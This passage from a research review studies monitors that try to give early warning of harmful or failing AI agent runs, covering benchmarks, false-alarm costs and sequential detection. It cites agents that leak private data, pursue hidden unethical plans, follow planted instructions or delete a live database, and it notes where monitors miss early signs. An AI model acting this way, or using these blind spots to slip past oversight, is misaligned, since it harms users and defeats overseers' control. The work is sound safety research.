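The two-step limit also does not fully match how Gu and colleagues train their monitor. They reward it for asking a question at any step from the signal onwards. If the signal comes three steps before the harm, a question at that step earns the full reward in training but can count as early in the test. They measure from the last preventable step partly because their test runs contain few actions before the harm. The limit is reasonable for such short runs, but in a run of 50 steps it would penalise many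 useful warnings.

A better test is whether the monitor had any evidence when it raised the alarm. In the customer-data run, an alarm at step 1 has a lead of five steps but no evidence behind it, so it is right only by luck. An alarm at step 3 has a shorter lead, but it can include a question about a specific file. Researchers don't yet have the reliable signal labels needed to apply this test.

Pairs of runs can partly replace them. Gu and colleagues matched 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task and counted how often a monitor flagged only the unsafe one. Qwen3-4B, the small model they started from, flagged the unsafe run in 91% of pairs, but it flagged both runs in 55% and only the unsafe run in 36%. Their final 4B monitor flagged only the unsafe run in 75.5% of pairs.

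### The smallest useful set of numbers

A study of early warning should report at least these four things, all from one threshold that the researchers fixed before the test:

1. the false alarm rate per harmless run, as measured in the test, with the typical lengths of harmless and harmful runs
2. timely recall
3. the share of harmful runs in which the first alarm came two or more steps before the last preventable step, one step before it, at it, and later or never
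4. the same figures for random alarms, tuned to give the same false alarm rate.

If the monitor can ask questions as well as stop the agent, the study should count the two separately.

Gu and colleagues come close to this standard. Their 4B monitor flagged 20% of safe runs. On unsafe runs, its first alarm came two or more steps early in 19.5% of cases, one step early in 29.4% and at the last preventable step in 29.7%, and it was late or missing in 21.3%. They don't report the random comparison, but it can be estimated. Random alarms with the same false alarm rate would put the first alarm in the last two steps of about 4% of ten-step runs and 13% of three-step runs, assuming that harmless runs are as long as harmful ones and that the harm comes at the final step. The monitor's first alarm came in the last two preventable steps in 59% of unsafe runs.

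## How early can a monitor tell a harmful run from a harmless one?

No monitor can tell two runs apart before they differ. At step 4 of the customer-data run and its benign twin, a monitor's recall therefore equals its false alarm rate at any threshold, however capable the model is. The best score it can give is the base rate, the share of runs with this beginning that end in harm. If one in 50 of them ends in a leak, 49 out of 50 alarms at step 4 will be false.

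A similar limit applies to any collection of runs. Let P(x) be the share of harmful runs whose first t steps are x, and Q(x) the share of harmless runs with the same first t steps. The largest gap between recall and false alarm rate that any monitor can achieve by step t is

Jₜ = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible prefix of t steps. Jₜ is 0 if harmful and harmless runs begin in the same ways and in the same proportions, and 1 if they never share a prefix. It can't fall as t grows, because a monitor that has seen five steps has also seen the first four. For the customer-data run and its twin, Jₜ is 0 through step 4 and jumps to 1 at step 5 if the monitor reads the attachment. If it doesn't, Jₜ is still 0 when the agent sends the message.

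Nobody can calculate Jₜ for real agents, since most prefixes occur only once. But it shows why the origin of the harm matters. A malicious request differs from an honest one before step 1, but a run that goes wrong through a mistake may not differ from a harmless run until the mistake happens.

Gu and colleagues built 512 pairs of exact twins but used them only for training. Tests of early detection compare runs that can differ from the first step in the task, the request or the wording. A high early score may therefore reflect either real signs of harm or one of these other differences.

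### Forecasts that depend on the type of task

The average warning of 3.7 steps that Dhodapkar and Pishori report would mean an alarm around step 2 of the customer-data run.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). They then counted how often agents moved from one level to another in 285 training runs, all in simulated environments. These counts define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each move depends only on the current level.

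Take an agent at the mild level. After its next step it is still at mild 74% of the time, it has risen to elevated 13% of the time, and it has committed a violation 13% of the time. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The agent can therefore commit a violation within two steps by doing so at once, after another step at mild, or after a step at elevated:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.235.

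An agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for an agent at the critical level, which is supposed to be worse. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that mild states are especially common in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states occur in all kinds of task. They therefore fitted a separate chain to each type of task. In these chains, the chance of a violation within five steps is 56% to 67% in data handling and below 5% in system administration and debugging, whatever level the agent starts from.

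With separate chains, whether the monitor raises an alarm depends little on what the agent does. Dhodapkar and Pishori favour a threshold of around 0.4 to 0.5, which a data-handling run exceeds from the start and a debugging run can never reach. This would explain why the rule described earlier, which uses only the type of task, scores as well as the monitor. If the 72 test runs have the same mix as the full collection, that rule would catch 36 of the 38 violations and flag 4 of the 34 safe runs, as the monitor did. A version of the chain that also took the previous level into account got identical results.

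Another problem is that the violation label doesn't depend on what a message contains, so the benign twin counts as a violation too. A run becomes a violation once the agent has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, which are the same facts the monitor tracks. When the user has asked the agent to read private data and send a message, predicting a violation is close to predicting that the agent will finish its job. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some agents they counted as violators may have filtered the sensitive content properly.

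The label also makes it hard to interpret how the monitor compares with a language model, Claude Haiku, because a harmless summary that Haiku correctly let through could count as a miss. Judging each step alone, Haiku caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. With the three most recent actions as context, both rates rose, to 57.9% and 47.1%.

Lin and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on the same collection, kept its labels, and got even better results. The monitor raised an alarm before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe runs. With samples that small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99% for unsafe runs and from 1% to 18% for safe ones. The monitor also reads the task instruction, so it too could have learned which types of task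 end in violations.

The closest competing monitors in that test raised an early alarm in 87.1% of unsafe runs. No whole number of runs out of 27 gives that percentage, but 27 out of 31 does, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same runs. One of them, GuardAgent, also flagged two-thirds of the safe runs.

### Signs of a hidden plan

*PreAct-Bench* pairs each unethical run with an ethical run of the same task, so a monitor can't tell them apart by the type of task. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five subject areas, both when the monitor is given all of the preparation before the open wrongdoing and when it is given only the first 40%, or about two of six steps. A monitor that flagged every run would score 0.667.

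| Monitor | First 40% of the preparation | All of the preparation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the runs | 0.816 | 0.852 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.258 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not reported | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B, without extended reasoning | 0.266 | 0.796 |
| Classifier on Llama-3.3-70B's activations | 0.044 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.040 to 0.150 | 0.175 to 0.261 |

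General-purpose models can often identify a harmful run just before the wrongdoing. Dedicated guard models do badly at this, probably because their developers trained them to recognise openly harmful text, and the steps before the wrongdoing contain none.

GPT-5.4 missed 30.8% of the unethical runs but flagged none of the roughly 500 ethical ones. However, a sample of 500 can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. If one run in a thousand were harmful, only about one in ten alarms from a monitor with that false alarm rate and the same recall would be correct. Gemma3-27B has a higher F1 score and missed only 13.9% of the unethical runs, but it flagged more of the ethical ones. If 8% of runs were unethical, only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

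Extended reasoning made most of the Qwen3 models miss more unethical runs. GPT-5-mini sorted these misses and mostly found that the models either took formal procedures as a sign of good faith or judged each step alone and missed the overall pattern. The extra caution helped one model, Qwen3-8B. The share of unethical runs it missed rose from 31.8% to 44.5%, but the share of its alarms that would be right at the 8% base rate rose from 45% to 83%.

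The results for the first 40% are much harder to interpret. Most models recognised almost nothing that early, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o did well. GPT-5-mini wrote the runs, so it may recognise its own phrasing. GPT-4o scored better on the first 40% than on all the preparation, even though the preparation includes the first 40% and an ideal monitor could have ignored the later steps. Perhaps those steps made the runs look less harmful to GPT-4o, or perhaps it picked up something in the early wording that has little to do with ethics. Either way, the result is weak evidence that two steps are enough.

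The runs could easily contain such clues. The two runs in a pair share a task but not their opening steps, so a monitor could tell them apart as early as step 1. The developers also removed suspicious phrases from only the unethical runs, and this editing may have left traces.

The human score of 0.907 is probably too high an estimate of human foresight. People averaged only about 0.83 when they judged complete runs, which should have been easier because the wrongdoing was in plain view. The human score also covers a sample of the runs, and the developers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3.

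### Looking further ahead

A developer can also train a monitor to look further ahead, and *PrefixGuard* tests how much extra warning this gives. In the September 2026 version, the monitor converts each step into a standard record of the action and its result, then updates its estimate of the chance that the run will fail within a set number of further steps. The developers trained separate monitors for different horizons, from three steps to the rest of the run.

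The developers tested the monitors on web browsing (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), command-line work (TerminalBench) and mixed tasks (SkillsBench). In the table, lead is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, with missed runs counted as zero. They set every threshold to give a false alarm rate of about 10%.

| Test set | Horizon | Failed runs caught | Lead | Successful runs flagged |
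|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 51.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| WebArena | Rest of the run | 65.7% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 99.7% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| τ²-Bench | Rest of the run | 87.8% | 55.3% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 74.1% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| SkillsBench | 24 steps | 54.9% | 27.2% | 7.9% |
| SkillsBench | Rest of the run | 69.6% | 56.0% | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 96.4% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
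| TerminalBench | Rest of the run | 87.9% | 62.3% | 10.9% |

A longer horizon always increased the lead, but it reduced the share of failures caught on three of the four test sets. The share rose only on WebArena. With a long horizon, the training labels mark many early prefixes as dangerous when they still look ordinary, which makes it harder to choose a good threshold.

The warning a person gets can be longer than the monitor's horizon. On TerminalBench, the monitor with a three-step horizon raised its first alarm with 22.4% of the run remaining on average, which is about eight steps in a run of average length. Many of those alarms were technically premature because the run did not end within three steps, but they were still useful because the run did fail.

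The longest leads may depend heavily on the monitor having seen the same tasks in training. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and TerminalBench has more than 34,000 runs of only 89 tasks. A monitor could learn that runs of a certain task usually fail and raise an alarm as soon as it recognises the task. The developers acknowledge that they haven't measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

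DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no such training, judged whether each of 200 prefixes would lead to failure within three steps. On SkillsBench and TerminalBench, it ranked failing prefixes above the others about as well as guessing would. This suggests that the signs of failure are either too subtle to recognise without examples or specific to the tasks and agents in the data.

More basically, these monitors predict whether an agent will fail at its task, not whether it will cause harm. The developers checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules of a retail shop, such as where a refund may go. The agents broke at least one rule in 21 of the 265 successful runs and 19 of the 94 failed ones. Failed runs were therefore more than twice as likely to include a violation. But just over half of the runs with a violation were successes, so even a perfect predictor of failure would have missed them.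 The customer-data run would probably count as a success too, because the consultant receives the summary.

Monitoring for failure does have one advantage, because a struggling agent often shows signs of trouble. In one pair of runs, a customer couldn't send picture messages. Both agents diagnosed the problem and topped up the customer's data in the same way. One then checked the phone's network settings and fixed the fault. The other called a tool that didn't exist and repeated earlier repairs, and the monitor raised its first alarm at step 13 of 20. By then the runs had diverged, but someone could still have helped the agent in the remaining seven steps.

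### The last two steps

Monitors that judge each action before it executes give less warning, but the evidence for them is better. In 59% of unsafe runs, the smaller of Gu and colleagues' two monitors first intervened in the last two steps at which harm could still be prevented. In another 21%, it intervened too late or never.

Their larger monitor, with 8 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, missed only 10.9% of the 1,260 unsafe runs in which the agent acted at least once before the harm. It stopped 29.3% of them at the last preventable step and intervened earlier in about 60%, compared with 49% for the smaller monitor. It also flagged more harmless runs, so its higher recall seems to come partly from flagging runs more readily, and not only from better distinguishing harmful runs from harmless ones.

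The next table compares several monitors on all five of Gu and colleagues' test sets, which contain 4,033 runs. The miss rates are higher than in the timing results, probably because this comparison includes runs whose first action was already harmful.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed or flagged too late | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
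| Gu and colleagues, larger | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Gu and colleagues, smaller | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ToolSafe | 39.4% | 24.2% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |

AgentDoG misses the fewest unsafe runs, but only because it flags most runs, safe or unsafe. The two large general-purpose models best balance catching unsafe runs against flagging safe ones, given only instructions on how to monitor. Claude Sonnet 5 still flags more than one in ten safe runs. These test sets contain many runs that look dangerous, so the false alarm rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

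To test whether a monitor can learn to hold back without missing more harm, Gu and colleagues trained their smaller monitor with the false-alarm rules described earlier and explanations of real violations. Interventions two or more steps early fell from 22.8% to 19.5% of unsafe runs, and the share of safe runs flagged fell slightly, from 20.9% to 20.0%. However, late or missed interventions rose from 20.2% to 21.3%. In pairs of runs with the same task, the monitor flagged both the safe and the unsafe run 16.5% of the time, down from 23.2% without the extra feedback.

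The harmful and harmless runs in these pairs are not exactly matched, so they can't show what triggered the alarms one step before the harm. Real evidence, such as personal details in a draft, probably triggered some of them. A sensitive topic may have triggered others, which would then have stopped an exactly matched harmless run too.

Lin and colleagues' results outside their training data also suggest that most of the evidence comes late. They ran their monitor, with its thresholds unchanged, on ASSE-Security, a test set that covers data leaks, stolen credentials and planted instructions. The monitor flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs at some point, but only 34.8% before the first hazard, and it flagged 9.8% of safe runs. On two other sets, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, it flagged 29.4% and 13.6% of safe runs, and its mean lead was about a third of a step. Lin and colleagues note that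 all three sets mainly test immediate hazards. A short lead may therefore be the right result, because many earlier steps contain nothing to warn about.

Some earlier steps do contain useful evidence, though. When Lin and colleagues removed the part of the monitor that learns from the steps leading up to a hazard, early alarms on ASSE-Security fell from 34.8% to 25.8% of unsafe runs, while false alarms rose from 9.8% to 24.9% of safe runs. This is fairly good evidence that the history of a run helps a monitor judge the current action, even when it gives little basis for an early alarm. In their example of slowly building risk, an agent is updating vulnerable software. The monitor lets it inspect the system and intervenes only at the hazardous action.

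### Reading a model's internal states

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can contain information that doesn't appear in its written verdict. In Li and colleagues' monitor, an outside model reads the run, and a smaller network looks for recurring patterns in that model's activations and updates a risk score after every step.

On a test set called ATBench, this score separated unsafe from safe runs much better than rival monitors did while the runs were still in progress. Li and colleagues' best version scored 82.2 and the best rival 62.9, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. But the monitor flagged only 41% to 48% of unsafe runs before they ended, depending on the outside model. Some of those alarms may also have come after the harm, because Li and colleagues measured how long before the end of the run each alarm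 came.

They also trained the monitor in other ways, and the results show how much accuracy it loses by raising alarms earlier. When they labelled every prefix of an unsafe run as unsafe, the share of unsafe runs it caught early on ATBench rose from 41.4% to 86.9%, but only 56.6% of its early alarms were right. About half of the runs in the set are unsafe, so this is little better than flagging runs at random. A version that scored each step separately, without tracking how the run developed, was right in 95.8% of its early alarms but caught only 23.2% of unsafe runs early. Apparently, a few single steps are very strong evidence that a run is unsafe, but most unsafe runs don't contain such a step before the end.

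The monitor is worse at separating harmful runs from harmless ones on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues trained it on ATBench and tested it on two other sets. Its separation score was 62.7 on one, compared with 76.9 for a monitor trained on that set, and 69.7 on the other, compared with 96.9. Early detection was higher on both, which they present as a sign that the warnings carry over to new data. But overall accuracy was 12 and 18 points lower while recall was almost the same, so the monitor was mostly raising more false alarms.

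Lin and colleagues found the same weakness when they retrained this monitor on Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs. It flagged 20% to 36% of safe runs on each of four test sets. On Agent Security Bench, it flagged 21.8% of safe runs and only 16.2% of unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing. The Llama classifier in *PreAct-Bench*, which also reads activations, detected almost nothing in the first 40% of the preparation.

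All of these systems read the activations of an outside model processing the record, not those of the agent itself. The agent's own activations might reveal more, for instance that it already intends to include the raw data, and they might help if the monitor's prefix leaves out the agent's private reasoning. But they would not remove the limit set by shared prefixes. A model computes its activations from the text it has processed, so if the same agent has processed exactly the same text in two runs, its activations are essentially the same in both. A monitor could at best learn that this agent is, say, 80% likely to attach the wrong file, but not which of the two runs will be harmful.

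### Which early signs carry information?

Li and colleagues inspected the patterns their monitor had learned on ATBench. For each pattern, they collected the steps that matched it most strongly and counted how many came from unsafe runs.

| Pattern in the agent's behaviour | Share of matching steps from unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| A search returns irrelevant pages and the agent carries on with them | 96.7% |
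| A tool keeps returning irrelevant output and the agent retries | 90.0% |
| A retrieval fails and the agent continues its analysis anyway | 90.0% |
| The agent bases its analysis on unreliable data | 83.3% |
| The agent uses credentials and opens sensitive accounts | 56.7% |
| The agent gathers information at the start of a task | 56.7% |

About half of all the runs are unsafe, so the last two patterns barely help a monitor tell harmful runs from harmless ones. Using credentials was no more informative than gathering information, although it sounds alarming. The strong signs all concern how an agent responds when something goes wrong. The percentages are probably based on about 30 steps per pattern, and the runs are artificial, so the exact figures don't matter much. But the same kind of sign appeared in the agent that repeated its failed repairs and in the PocketOS agent, which looked for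 another token when its credentials didn't work.

In long tasks with many obstacles, an agent that presses on after a failure can give a monitor some warning several steps ahead. The best evidence comes from customer service and command-line work, and most of it concerns failed tasks rather than harm. An agent that ignores a failed search may produce a bad report without harming anyone, so this sign is a better reason to watch the run more closely than to stop it.

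When an agent is carrying out a hidden plan, several steps taken together can point to the plan before any single step does. In *PreAct-Bench*, strong general-purpose models recognised most such plans by the end of the preparation. Those plans are artificial, and a real agent with a hidden aim might leave fewer or different traces. There is no reliable evidence yet that a monitor can recognise a plan from its first two steps.

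Tasks that involve both private data and messages to outsiders are riskier than most, and a monitor can identify them from the request. The step where the agent reads the private data adds little further evidence of risk. In the customer-data run, the useful evidence is the content that the agent saves at step 3 and attaches at step 5.

In system administration and debugging, Dhodapkar and Pishori found no state that predicted a violation. The violations they studied all involve sending sensitive data over a network, so deleting a live database wouldn't necessarily count as one. Still, their result is consistent with the real incidents that were mix-ups, which gave little or no warning before the harmful command.

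Planted instructions fall in between, because a monitor may detect the text early but be unable to tell whether the agent will follow it. On the test sets with many such attacks, most of Lin and colleagues' correct alarms came at or after the hazardous action.

Researchers could test how much of this early information is real by using pairs of runs that are identical up to the boundary. They could remove Gu and colleagues' 512 pairs from a monitor's training data, run the monitor on both halves of each pair, and record its score at every step. Any difference in scores before the boundary would reveal a fault in the test. The scores on the shared steps would show how often the monitor flags a beginning that could still end harmlessly.

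## What does an earlier alarm cost?

A monitor that looks for early signs of danger has to judge nearly every step in a run, not just the few that could be openly dangerous. Each judgement is another chance to stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong.

### Fifty checks on a harmless run

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless run of 50 steps at least once is

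1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

Suppose also that one run in 1,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of those. Out of 100,000 runs, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 39,500 harmless ones, so about 0.23% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set like *PreAct-Bench*, where half of the runs are unethical, about 70% of its alarms would be correct.

If the developer cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% per step, the monitor would flag about 500 harmless runs, and about 15% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 55,000 harmless steps.

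Assuming that recall stays at 90% is generous, because a stricter monitor usually misses more. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a simple monitor that warns when a software agent is stuck in a loop. At a setting that produced no false alarms in the test, it caught only 11.3% of failed runs. If recall fell that far in our example, about 2% of the alarms at the 0.01% rate would be real, rather than 15%.

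The assumption of independent errors matters even more. A monitor that reacts to a feature of a task, such as a production password, will probably react to it again at the next step. The table shows how much these repeated errors can change the result when the monitor flags 1% of harmless steps.

| How the false alarms are spread | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
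| All in the same runs, at every step | 1% | 8.3% |
| Independently | 39.5% | 0.23% |
| Never twice in one run | 50% | 0.18% |

A developer therefore has to measure the rate per run rather than calculate it from the rate per step. Clustering reduces the number of interrupted runs, but the same users get interrupted repeatedly. Because of clustering, a second alarm on a run also adds little evidence to the first.

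In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), language models checked written chains of reasoning for errors one step at a time, and a single flagged step counted as flagging the whole chain. Claude Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound chains and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 82%. On average, the models were slightly less accurate than when they read each chain whole. Repeated checking may explain only part of this drop, because the models also couldn't see the rest of the chain when they checked a step.

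### Alarm now, or wait for the next step?

Whether an early alarm is worth its cost depends on what the monitor would lose by waiting. Suppose that a run has a 2% chance of ending in harm, that the harm would cost 100, and that a false alarm costs 1. Suppose also that an alarm always prevents the harm. Raising it now costs, on average,

0.98 × 1 = 0.98,

because 98 out of 100 such alarms interrupt a harmless run. Never raising it costs 0.02 × 100 = 2, so an immediate alarm looks worthwhile.

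But the monitor could also wait one step for a better check, one that catches 90% of bad runs and flags 1% of good ones. If that check still comes in time to stop the harm, waiting costs

0.02 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.21,

which is much less than 0.98. If there is an even chance that the harm comes before the check, waiting costs

0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 100 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.11,

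and the immediate alarm is cheaper. The two options break even when the chance that the harm comes first is about 43%.

| Chance that the harm comes before the next check | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice at a 2% risk | Risk above which an immediate alarm is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21 | Wait | 9.0% |
| 25% | 0.66 | Wait | 3.0% |
| 50% | 1.11 | Alarm now | 1.8% |
| 100% | 2.01 | Alarm now | 1.0% |

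Speed and irreversibility justify early alarms more than suspicion alone does. If the monitor can still stop the harm later, even doubling the risk to 4% doesn't justify an immediate alarm. If the harm is about to happen, a 1% risk is enough. If somebody could undo the damage, so that the loss from the harm was 10 instead of 100, the loss from waiting would be only 0.21 even if the harm were certain to come first. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have made the damage reversible in the PocketOS case.

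At step 4 of the customer-data run, a monitor that reads attachments should wait, because step 5 will show what the agent attaches and the agent can't leak anything until step 6. Waiting could be the wrong choice if the agent had a tool that attached and sent a file in one action and the monitor ran only after each action. But the developer could remove most of that risk without an earlier alarm by checking the action before it executes.

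The costs here are invented, and the result depends on the next step bringing new information. Waiting from step 1 to step 2 would give the monitor almost none. The result also depends on what the alarm does. If it only asks the user a question, the answer would prevent the harm, and a needless question costs 0.1, then asking now costs 0.098, which is less than the cost of waiting in every row of the table.

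*RESCUE* (2026) estimates the value of stepping in for robots by comparing what happens with and without an intervention. The chance to save a failing run often disappeared early, which supports early alarms. With one robot model, an alarm at a random moment came too late in about 73% of the failures that someone could have rescued. But the earliest intervention wasn't always the best, because in 8 of 20 episodes the chance that a rescue would succeed both rose and fell over time. Acting on one monitor's alarms was also estimated to do more harm than good, even though its false alarm rate was only 2.3%.

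### Letting evidence build up

Statisticians have studied the choice between stopping and waiting since the 1940s. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares two explanations of a series of observations. Applied to an agent, it would keep a running total,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + log [ P(step t | harmful run) / P(step t | harmless run) ].

A step that is five times as common in harmful runs adds log 5 (about 1.6) to the total, and a step that is more common in harmless runs reduces it. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α), where α is the false alarm rate for the whole run and β is the share of harmful runs it may miss. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the threshold is log 90 (about 4.5), so three such steps in a row would trigger an alarm. If the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)), about −2.3, the monitor classifies the run as harmless. Wald and Jacob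 Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

This solves the problem of repeated checks in principle, because the 1% limit covers the whole run however long it is. The problem of rare harm remains. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a run whose total reaches the threshold still has only about an 8% chance of being harmful.

Wald's test treats a run as harmful or harmless from the start, which suits a malicious request. But the agent in the customer-data run starts out normally and goes wrong later. Detecting that kind of shift is called quickest change detection. The observations follow one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change while keeping false alarms below a limit.

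E. S. Page proposed the best-known rule in 1954, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log ratio for step t).

The monitor raises an alarm when the total, W, passes a threshold. W can't fall below zero, so an agent's earlier good behaviour can't offset later evidence against it. Without that floor, 20 ordinary steps that each subtracted 0.2 would leave W at −4, and it would take 8.5 units of evidence to reach a threshold of 4.5.

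*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a series of noisy readings whose average rises after the 500th by too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner, but it would also raise a false alarm at reading 112.

Albert Shiryaev's rule uses a probability instead of a total. Let p be the probability that the agent has already gone wrong, and ρ the chance that it goes wrong at the next step. Before reading that step, the monitor raises p to q = p + (1 − p)ρ. If the step is L times as likely from an agent that has gone wrong, the new probability is

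qL / (qL + 1 − q).

If ρ = 0.1% and each step has L = 20, the first step raises the probability p from 0 to about 2%, the risk in the calculation above, and the second raises it to about 30%. When its assumptions hold, this rule gives the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm.

No rule can avoid the delay entirely. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

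log(1/α) / D,

where α is now the false alarm rate per step and D is the average log ratio of a step after the change. At a rate of 0.01% per step, log(1/α) is 9.2. If each step after the change is typically 2.7 times as likely from an agent that has gone wrong, D is 1 and the delay is about nine steps. In the customer-data run, the agent sends the file three steps after saving the personal details. To raise an alarm within three steps, the monitor would need steps that are typically about 20 times as likely. The formula is only approximate for such short runs, but it shows why weak signs can't give both an early alarm and few false ones.

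Xie and colleagues also describe the older Shewhart chart, which looks only at the latest observation and gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. When a command would delete a live database, there is no later step to wait for, so the Shewhart chart is a better model than one that accumulates evidence.

A monitor can combine the two approaches, as two cases in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) show. In one, an agent changing browser settings added an unexpected command at step 5, and the monitor intervened at that step. In the other, an agent finished adjusting a computer's volume at step 4 but carried on with plausible confirmation steps. No single one of these was serious enough to trigger an alarm, but together they triggered one at step 6.

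### Which assumptions do agents violate?

The basic versions of these rules assume that observations are independent once we know whether the change has happened. An agent's steps aren't independent, because it reads its own history before each action. If a login fails and the agent retries three times, a monitor that adds up all four suspicious steps counts much the same evidence four times. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that uses the probability of each observation given everything before it. This solves the problem in theory, but the developer needs a good model of what an agent normally does after any possible history.

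The rules also depend on knowing what behaviour looks like after the change. For agents, that would take many examples of each kind of harm. Xie and colleagues discuss methods that consider a range of possible changes and use the one that fits the data best, but these usually take more computation, and somebody still has to specify the range. Normal behaviour may also change, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them.

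In the basic theory, a change is also permanent, but an agent may do one wrong thing and then return to normal. For example, it might save personal details to a file at step 3 and draft a harmless summary at step 4. CUSUM would count the summary as evidence that nothing was wrong, although the details would still be in the file.

Perhaps the most important difference is in how much harm a delay does. The theory minimises the average number of steps between the change and the alarm, which treats each step of delay as equally harmful. With an agent, delay may do no harm for many steps, then a great deal once the last chance to prevent damage has passed. A rule with a short average delay could still miss that chance in the runs that matter most.

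*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to the related problem of detecting when a language model starts making things up, using 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained invented material. Itkin calculated that an ideal detector could react in about 1.3 tokens if it raised one false alarm per 100 tokens. That figure rests on a simplified model of the data and may be too optimistic. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the misses included, their average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

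That false alarm rate was also lenient. A typical response had about 120 tokens, so limiting false alarms to 1% of responses would require a rate of about 0.01% per token if the errors were independent. Most of the best detector's advantage over a simple one came from judging each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence across tokens. If the same is true of agents, a developer would gain more from showing the monitor the attachment than from improving how it accumulates evidence.

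*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for agents that doesn't require their steps to be independent. The test takes another model's scores for an agent's steps and calculates how many times more likely the whole sequence so far is in failed runs than in successful ones. In successful runs, the true ratio averages 1 at every step, so it reaches 20 in at most one in 20 of them, however many times the monitor checks. More generally, by Ville's inequality, an alarm at a ratio of 1/α keeps the false alarm rate per run at or below α.

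But nobody knows the true ratio, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimated it from earlier runs. With these estimates, a variant of the 1/α threshold raised more false alarms than its target allowed on two of three test sets. Their final method therefore sets the threshold from the scores of known successful runs.

### Setting a threshold for a false alarm budget

Conformal methods, such as Lin and colleagues' procedure described earlier, set thresholds this way. Because each harmless run contributes its highest score, the budget covers every check in the run, whether or not the errors are correlated.

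Sadhuka and colleagues show what can go wrong without this step. The table gives results at a 40% false alarm target for agents answering questions that require several searches.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| The latest score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| The latest score passes a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| The accumulated ratio passes a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |

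A score of 0.4 is supposed to mean a 40% chance of success, not a 40% false alarm rate. Both calibrated rules met the target, and the accumulated ratio separated failed from successful runs much better. On a set of mathematics problems with a 30% target, it also stopped failed runs earlier, after an average of 5.5 steps compared with at least 6.8 for the other rules.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found the opposite about timing. A single calibrated threshold flagged wrong mathematical solutions after about half of their steps, while the accumulated ratio caught more of them but much later. The results may differ because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the solutions that each method caught, which makes a method look slower if it also catches difficult cases late. The quality of the score also mattered a great deal. At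 a false alarm rate of about 30%, a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, compared with about 50% for a score that takes little compute and is based on the confidence of the model that wrote the solutions.

Keeping false alarms rare requires a lot of data. To limit them to 0.1% of harmless runs, the standard method needs at least 999 harmless runs to set the threshold. With fewer, it sets the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single harmful run mislabelled as harmless could make the threshold too high.

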